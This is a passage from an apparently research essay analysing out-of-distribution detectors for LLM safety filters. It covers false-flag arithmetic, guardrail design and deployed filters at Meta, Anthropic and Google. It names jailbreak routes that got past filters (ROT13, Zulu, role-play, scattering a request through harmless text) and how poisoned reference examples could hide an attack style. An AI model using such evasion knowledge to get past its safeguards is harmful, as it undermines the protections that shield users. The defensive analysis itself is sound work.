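The covariance matrix may explain why 20 conversations were enough. Suppose that Swahili conversations lie 200 standard deviations from the mean in a direction where the reference conversations hardly vary. Adding 20 of them to 40,000 reference conversations raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 1 + 200²/2,000 = 21, which shrinks the distance to 200/√21, or about 44. However far away the new group starts, this distance can't end up above √2,000, or about 45.

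The same change would also make harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar. The benchmark's Swahili set contains only safe conversations, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the change would reduce protection in that language. It also doesn't test whether Swahili examples would prevent false alarms on Faroese or on harmless puzzles written in code. Lee and Kang's results give some reason to doubt that they would, because what their detectors learned from one unfamiliar dataset often didn't carry over to another.

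The repair depends above all on someone noticing the harmless category. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a way to look for unfamiliar categories in a commercial guardrail made by the security company Sangfor. Their system measures each conversation's average distance from its ten nearest training examples and groups the conversations whose distance is above the 99th percentile of the training data. When a group reaches 30 conversations, security staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise. A group of Swahili questions found this way could supply the 20 examples. In this design, an unusual but harmless conversation takes up some of the staff's time, whereas in MOOD's combined score it counts towards a flag.

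Without such a process, an operator might raise the threshold to stop the complaints. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) warns that this would let more unsafe text through, and advises against replacing trained classifiers with detectors fitted only to safe text. MOOD's combination keeps the classifier, but the risk remains because both components share one threshold. Raising that threshold enough to admit Swahili text would also let through some unsafe conversations that the guard model alone would have caught.

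### Filtering prompts before the model answers

MOOD's guard models and detectors take whole conversations as input, including the assistant's replies, which a filter on user input would not have. In the audit rules for scheming, sycophancy and controlling, only the reply makes a conversation unusual, so an input filter given the question about spark plugs would have nothing to detect. The prompts in the insecure-code and function-calling sets may be unusual because they contain code or lists of functions, but the failure is still the assistant's.

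Only the jailbreak set tests the detection of unsafe requests, and its 70.0% recall may overstate how well an input filter would do, because the test included the assistant's answers as well as the prompts. One prompt hides a question about sabotaging an airliner's navigation system in ROT13, a code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The assistant's answer is in plain English, which could help the guard model recognise the subject. Rerunning the test on the prompts alone would show how much the answers contributed.

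The jailbreak set also has no harmless counterpart. Swahili is the benchmark's only unfamiliar harmless text, so we don't know how often the combined filter would flag a harmless message in ROT13 or a harmless request for fiction. Some of the gain on jailbreaks may come from detecting the encoding or fictional framing rather than the harmful request.

*AdaptiveGuard* reports that its distance detector, which reads only prompts, caught 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks with a precision of 96.8%. But unlike Feng and colleagues, its developers had trained the guard model with other jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar text, so *AdaptiveGuard*'s higher figure may partly reflect what the model had learned about jailbreaks in general.

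Ming and colleagues later compared AdaptiveGuard with their own system on six threats that had got past Sangfor's guardrail. AdaptiveGuard's detector flagged nothing for two of them, misinformation about territorial sovereignty and misinformation that could cause physical harm, because the prompts looked like ordinary text. On the other four (gambling requests, role-play, requests rewritten in classical Chinese and requests disguised with mathematical symbols), it flagged between 20% and 60% of the examples. About half of those examples were harmless by design, so the percentages don't measure recall, and some of the flagged prompts may have been harmless requests in the same unusual style.

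## What would a detector do on live traffic?

Test sets often contain about as many attacks as harmless prompts. On a live service, attacks may be one prompt in thousands, so even a low false positive rate would produce far more false flags than true ones. Whether a detector is worth having depends largely on what the service does with flagged prompts.

### A million prompts

As an illustration, suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 1%, roughly what Feng and colleagues reported for jailbreaks when they added two detectors to their guard model. The filter flags 70 attacks and 9,999 harmless prompts, so only about 0.7% of the prompts it flags are attacks.

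The ratio of true to false flags has two parts:

true flags / false flags = (attacks / harmless prompts) × (recall / false positive rate)

Here the ratio of recall to false positive rate is 70, but there are 9,999 harmless prompts for every attack, so fewer than 1% of flags would be right. For half the flags to be right at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.007%.

The 1% false-positive rate holds only for harmless prompts that resemble the reference set. Suppose 2% of a million prompts are harmless but unfamiliar, and the filter flags 97.8% of them, as Feng and colleagues' filter did with Swahili. It would wrongly flag 19,560 of those 20,000 prompts and 9,799 of the other harmless ones, so the people who send 2% of the prompts would get about two-thirds of the roughly 29,400 false flags.

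Feng and colleagues' guard model alone caught 46.3% of the jailbreaks and flagged none of the Swahili. On this traffic it would catch 46 attacks and wrongly flag 9,799 prompts. Adding the detectors would therefore catch 24 more attacks but wrongly flag 19,560 more prompts, or over 800 for each extra attack. On a service with no unfamiliar harmless traffic, adding them would catch the same 24 attacks with no extra false flags, because both filters wrongly flag 1% of familiar prompts. A developer deciding whether to add a detector needs to know how much of the traffic is harmless and unfamiliar.

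A second check can remove most of the false flags. The last two rows of the table assume that it keeps 90% of the true flags and removes 99% of the false ones.

| Case | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmless traffic is familiar | 70 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 2% of traffic is harmless but unfamiliar | 70 | 29,359 | 0.2% |
| First case, after a second check | 63 | 100 | 39% |
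| Second case, after a second check | 63 | 294 | 18% |

The last row is probably too optimistic, because the second filter may also misclassify text unfamiliar to the first. If the second filter removed only 90% of the false flags on unfamiliar text, about 2,050 would remain and only 3% of flags would be correct.

Tests on AI agents (language models that use tools to carry out tasks) show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were attacks. The mix of harmless runs mattered as much as the number of attacks. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, the detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary runs and 38.7% of harmless runs chosen to be hard to tell from attacks.

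Published rates can make a detector look better than it is because researchers often set the threshold on the same harmless texts they use for the test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, sets its threshold this way and notes that a real service would have to choose one in advance. The chance of a false flag also grows with the number of documents an agent reads during a task. If an agent reads 20 harmless documents and the detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false flag is 18%, assuming the errors are independent.

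### Four responses to a flag

Wang and colleagues define a guardrail as something that either allows a text or blocks it and returns a refusal. An operator can also respond to flagged text in other ways, and the acceptable number of false flags varies widely with the response.

| Response | False flags it can tolerate | Who bears them |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the prompt | Very few | The user, who gets no answer |
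| Send it to a stronger classifier | Several percent of traffic | The operator, who pays for the computing, and the user, who may wait longer |
| Ask a person to review it | As many as the staff can read | The staff, and the user whose conversation they read |
| Log it for retraining | Many, if someone checks the labels | Future users, if wrong labels get into the training data |

Of the possible responses to a flagged prompt, refusal needs the lowest false positive rate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) say in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that an earlier Anthropic filter was hard to deploy partly because it refused 0.38% of production traffic. The filter in the example above would refuse 1% or more. Shire and Kim (2026) add in *PIDS-Bench* that a block at the input is final because the prompt never reaches the model, whereas a user can sometimes get past a model's own mistaken refusal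 by rephrasing.

False alarms can also be much more common on some subjects than on others. One prompt-injection detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on test data like its training data, but flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts that Shire and Kim took from public collections. They chose those prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rate on ordinary traffic would be lower, but a security engineer might see a rate close to that. Training on harmless prompts that imitate attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on similar artificial prompts, but many remained on the public prompts.

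Speakers of less common languages could have far more of their harmless prompts flagged. If a service refused every flagged prompt in the example, it would refuse about one in a hundred harmless prompts from an English speaker and nearly all of those from a Swahili speaker. Rephrasing wouldn't help the Swahili speaker unless they switched languages. The overall false positive rate would be only 2.9%, so an operator who checked only that figure could miss the problem. Reporting the rate for each language would reveal it.

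Sending flags to a stronger classifier makes a false flag much less harmful, but it can't recover an attack that the first stage missed. In the example, the first stage catches 70% of attacks and the second keeps 90% of those, so the system catches 63%. The first stage should therefore use a low threshold, which raises recall but produces more false flags. The second classifier also has to work in the languages that cause most of the flags. Otherwise it will repeat the first stage's mistakes, and Swahili speakers will still have harmless requests refused, after a longer wait.

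Time limits human review. At two minutes per flag, the 10,069 flags in the first case would take about 336 hours, while the 163 that remain after a second check would take under six. Some reviewers would also have to read Swahili. Review comes too late to stop an attack unless the service holds back its answer, but it can help staff identify a malicious account or notice a new method.

Only logging the flags lets a developer use an OOD detector without inconveniencing anyone, though it gives no protection at the time. The developer can read a sample of the flags, find out what kinds of unfamiliar text the service receives, and decide later whether a stronger response is justified.

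### Retraining on flagged prompts

*AdaptiveGuard* describes a guard model that learns from the prompts its OOD detector flags. The researchers developed it with Transurban, a toll-road company with a customer-service chatbot. They built the guard on GPT-2, which has only 137 million parameters, so that updates would be fast and need little compute.

The detector was trained on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts, all under 100 characters to match the questions Transurban's customers usually ask. It was also trained on 17,176 jailbreaks to separate ordinary prompts from unfamiliar ones. Many jailbreak templates are much longer than 100 characters, so the detector may partly be responding to length.

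The test set had 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds, including role-play scripts, ciphers and translations into Zulu. It also had 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of which were plainly worded unsafe requests. The detector performed best with the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training prompts' distances. The reported recall of 95.5% and precision of 96.8% imply that it flagged about 33 of the ordinary prompts, or 3.5%, although the threshold would flag only 1% of the training prompts.

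The high precision depends on more than half of the test prompts being jailbreaks. If the detector flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts on the service with 100 attacks in a million, it would catch about 96 attacks and raise about 35,000 false flags, a precision of only 0.3%.

To test how fast the guard learns, the researchers gave it one kind of jailbreak at a time and held back 50 examples of each kind for testing. After each prompt, they updated the guard with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The guard needed a median of 2 updates to reach its best detection rate on the held-back jailbreaks, compared with 4 for Llama Guard. The number of updates ranged from 2 to 38, and jailbreaks in Base64 and Zulu were among the slowest to learn.

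In another test, a single guard learned all ten kinds of attack one after another. When trained on all the available prompts, it caught every held-out example of each kind. The researchers conclude that it also remembers earlier attacks, but they describe testing it only on the kind it had just learned. To measure forgetting, they would need to retest the guard on the first kind after it had learned the tenth.

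The guard's F1 score on the 954 ordinary prompts, measured after each update, stayed at about 85% and varied by no more than 0.4 percentage points. The best Llama Guard model ended with a median of 80%. Updating all of the guard's parameters instead of using LoRA also gave a score of 80%.

These F1 scores are hard to interpret because two-thirds of the ordinary prompts were unsafe. A guard that labelled everything unsafe would catch every jailbreak and score 80.3%, if unsafe prompts are the positive class. Since the updates contained only attacks, there is an obvious risk that the guard would drift towards doing this. The LoRA version's score of 85% suggests that it did not drift that far, but the false positive rate on the 314 safe prompts, before and after the updates, would be a clearer test.

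A larger difference from a real service is that the researchers updated the guard only with jailbreaks the detector had correctly flagged. In the first case above, the detector would flag 143 harmless prompts for every attack. If a service labelled every flagged prompt unsafe, it would mostly train the guard to block harmless text. Fast learning would then be a disadvantage, because a guard that learns a jailbreak template from two examples might learn to block Swahili nearly as quickly.

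### Drift and wrong labels

A service's traffic changes over time, which engineers call drift. New attacks cause some drift, but so do harmless changes, such as a chatbot launching in another country or students starting to send exam questions. These harmless changes can make a fixed threshold flag more harmless prompts. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores and the threshold flags 1% of them. If their average score rises by half a standard deviation, the same threshold flags 3.4%, which adds about 24,000 false flags per million harmless prompts.

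An operator could reset the threshold every week to flag the highest-scoring 1% of prompts. This keeps the workload steady, but it can hide a surge in attacks. If attacks rose to 2% of traffic, a filter that flagged only 1% would miss at least half of them, even if they had the highest scores.

Updating the reference set is a better response when someone has checked the new examples. Adding 20 harmless conversations removed most of Feng and colleagues' false flags on Swahili. But adding 20 jailbreaks mislabelled as harmless might also make a whole style of attack look familiar, and an attacker might try to plant such examples there. The opposite mistake, labelling harmless prompts as unsafe, teaches the guard model to block them. If people leave because their prompts are blocked, later training data will contain fewer harmless examples from them, which will make the error harder to correct.

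Automatic labels worked for Piet and colleagues while attacks changed gradually. These labels would be least reliable after an abrupt change, which is when an OOD detector is supposed to be most useful. The prompts it flags are therefore poor candidates for automatic labelling.

Checking flagged prompts at random is slow when few are attacks. If 0.7% are attacks, a sample of 300 will contain about two. Grouping similar prompts first, as Ming and colleagues do, lets staff make one decision about a group of Swahili questions instead of judging hundreds separately. A developer should also test every updated guard on a fixed set of verified harmless prompts in many languages before using it on live traffic.

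### Filters that developers have described

Three large developers published papers in 2025 and 2026 about filters that they use or have tested on real traffic. All three deal with unfamiliar text, mostly through training data or a second classifier.

Meta's *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to OOD detection. It describes guardrails that Meta uses in production, including Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier trained to detect jailbreaks in users' prompts and in material from other sources. Its training adds a loss based on energy, the score computed from a classifier's logits. This loss penalises overconfident predictions on harmless prompts and is meant to reduce false positives on harmless text unlike the training data. The classifier still outputs a jailbreak score and has no separate score for unfamiliarity.

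On Meta's private English test, recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard to 97.5% for the larger version of Prompt Guard 2. AUROC fell from 0.987 to 0.980, so a developer comparing only AUROC would have missed the improvement. Chennabasappa and colleagues credit the new loss, but they also narrowed the classifier's task to explicit jailbreaks and gave it more varied training data. Without a version that changes only the loss, it is hard to know how much the loss contributed. On a test translated into eight other languages, the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.942, against 0.995 for the larger one.

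Anthropic's newer filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons escalates suspicious conversations for a closer check instead of refusing them immediately. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations, scores every conversation. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier built on a small Claude model examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran the filter on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, scoring conversations without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The 0.05% includes any real attacks the system caught, so it isn't a false positive rate.

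The errors of the probe and the second classifier were more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers, which helps explain why combining them worked well. The system keeps checking while the chatbot writes its answer, so it isn't purely an input filter. Cunningham and colleagues made this change after attackers got past an earlier input filter by scattering pieces of a harmful request through harmless text.

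Google DeepMind's probes read only the input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. The researchers also tested a system that allows prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores and sends the rest to a language model. When it sent 8% of prompts to the language model, it had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

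This system escalates prompts to the language model when the probe is uncertain, so it can miss an unfamiliar attack that the probe confidently scores low. An OOD detector could escalate prompts for being unfamiliar as well. That might help with long prompts, since Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. Redesigning the probes fixed much of that problem, but jailbreaks and conversations with several messages remained harder. An OOD detector would be less useful for separating malicious requests from legitimate security work, because the two often look alike.

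Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI has also used a two-stage system, whose first stage identifies high-risk subjects such as biology. That stage isn't an OOD detector either, because it can escalate a familiar question about biology and let through an unfamiliar one about poetry.

We found no separate novelty detector in the Meta, Anthropic or Google papers. This is weak evidence about what these companies use, because developers have reasons to keep parts of their filters secret, and it is no evidence about other large developers. The closest commercial example is Ming and colleagues' system for Sangfor's guardrail.

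Attackers who adapt to a known filter can evade it, so good results on a fixed test set give no worst-case guarantee.
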